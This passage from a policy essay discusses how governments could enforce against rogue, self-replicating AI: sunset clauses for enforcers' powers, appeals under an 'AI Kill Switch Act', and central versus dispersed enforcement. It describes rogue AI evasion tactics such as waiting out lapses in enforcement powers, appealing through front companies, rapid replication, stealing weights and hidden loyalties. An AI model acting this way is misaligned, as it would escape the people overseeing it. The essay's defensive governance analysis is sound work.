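Enforcers' powers could end automatically unless a legislature renews them. This would not slow enforcers in individual cases, but a late vote could leave them without powers for a time, and a rogue AI could wait for that gap. Renewal can also become routine. The national emergency that the United States declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60%. A similar rule for enforcers would let a government act quickly in an outbreak but require wider agreement to keep the powers for years. However, a minority could also end enforcement that was still necessary. It would be safer if only emergency powers, such as entering machines without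 a warrant, expired, while routine ones, such as checking customers' identities, continued.

#### Rights of appeal

According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order under the AI Kill Switch Act. Its first appeal would therefore go to the official who gave the order. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company could go to court within 60 days. Ignoring an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, so it would probably have to obey while it appealed. An honest company that used the full 48 hours could be offline for a week.

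An appeal gives a rogue AI no extra time if the system stays off until the appeal is decided. If it could keep running, a lineage that doubled every two days would grow almost sixfold before the Secretary answered. It makes sense to keep a suspected system paused but preserve its data, and the bill would require companies to keep the weights. An independent judge could hear urgent cases within hours. The agency could compensate people for its mistakes out of its own budget, which would make it more careful but perhaps slower to act on weak evidence.

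Rogue copies could also appeal through front companies. Their appeals would take up judges' time, but someone would have to appear and prove who owned the company, which might lead investigators to other copies.

### One command or many?

There is a good case for putting a single body in charge of enforcement. Many companies each hold some of the evidence of a rogue lineage, and OpenAI and Hugging Face matched theirs almost by accident. A central agency could compare such evidence every day. It could also close accounts at every provider at once, which providers acting separately would often fail to do. If enforcement failed, everyone would know whom to blame. Davidson and colleagues add that centralising AI development could ease the race between companies, leave more money for safety and make it harder for AI to steal its own weights.

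They still advise against it unless it is needed to reduce other risks. A single project would know far more than its inspectors about how to hide a loyalty in its systems, and it would have no competitors whose AI could check its work. If someone corrupted those systems, the whole government would be using the corrupted versions. Dispersed enforcers may miss some rogue copies, but a would-be dictator would have to win over or defeat several organisations, any of which could raise the alarm. This is a version of the rule that no member of an alliance should outweigh the rest.

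The choice between central and dispersed enforcement should depend partly on how fast the rogue AI spreads. Only a body with authority to act everywhere at once has much chance against a worm that spreads to thousands of machines in an hour. But Zhou and Freeman expect small replicators to take days to double. At that speed, separate agencies have time to compare evidence, and a few hours' discussion does little harm. These slower replicators seem more likely for now, which favours dispersed enforcement.

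A government can also centralise information without centralising force. A shared office would collect alerts, match evidence and propose a time for everyone to act. Each provider's enforcers would check the proposal before pausing anything, and courts would decide on deletion. For very fast outbreaks, the office could be allowed to pause machines everywhere for one hour, but not to delete or read files. Each pause would go on a public record.

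This arrangement needs several suppliers of roughly equal ability. If one company pulls far ahead, the separate agencies will probably all have to buy its AI, and a secret loyalty in that AI would affect all of them. Legislators would therefore need to watch the gap between the leading companies as closely as the number of rogue copies. That would be hard at present because companies choose what to disclose about their internal systems. Pistillo and colleagues want a common standard for reporting to government how much work, review and decision-making each company has handed to AI.
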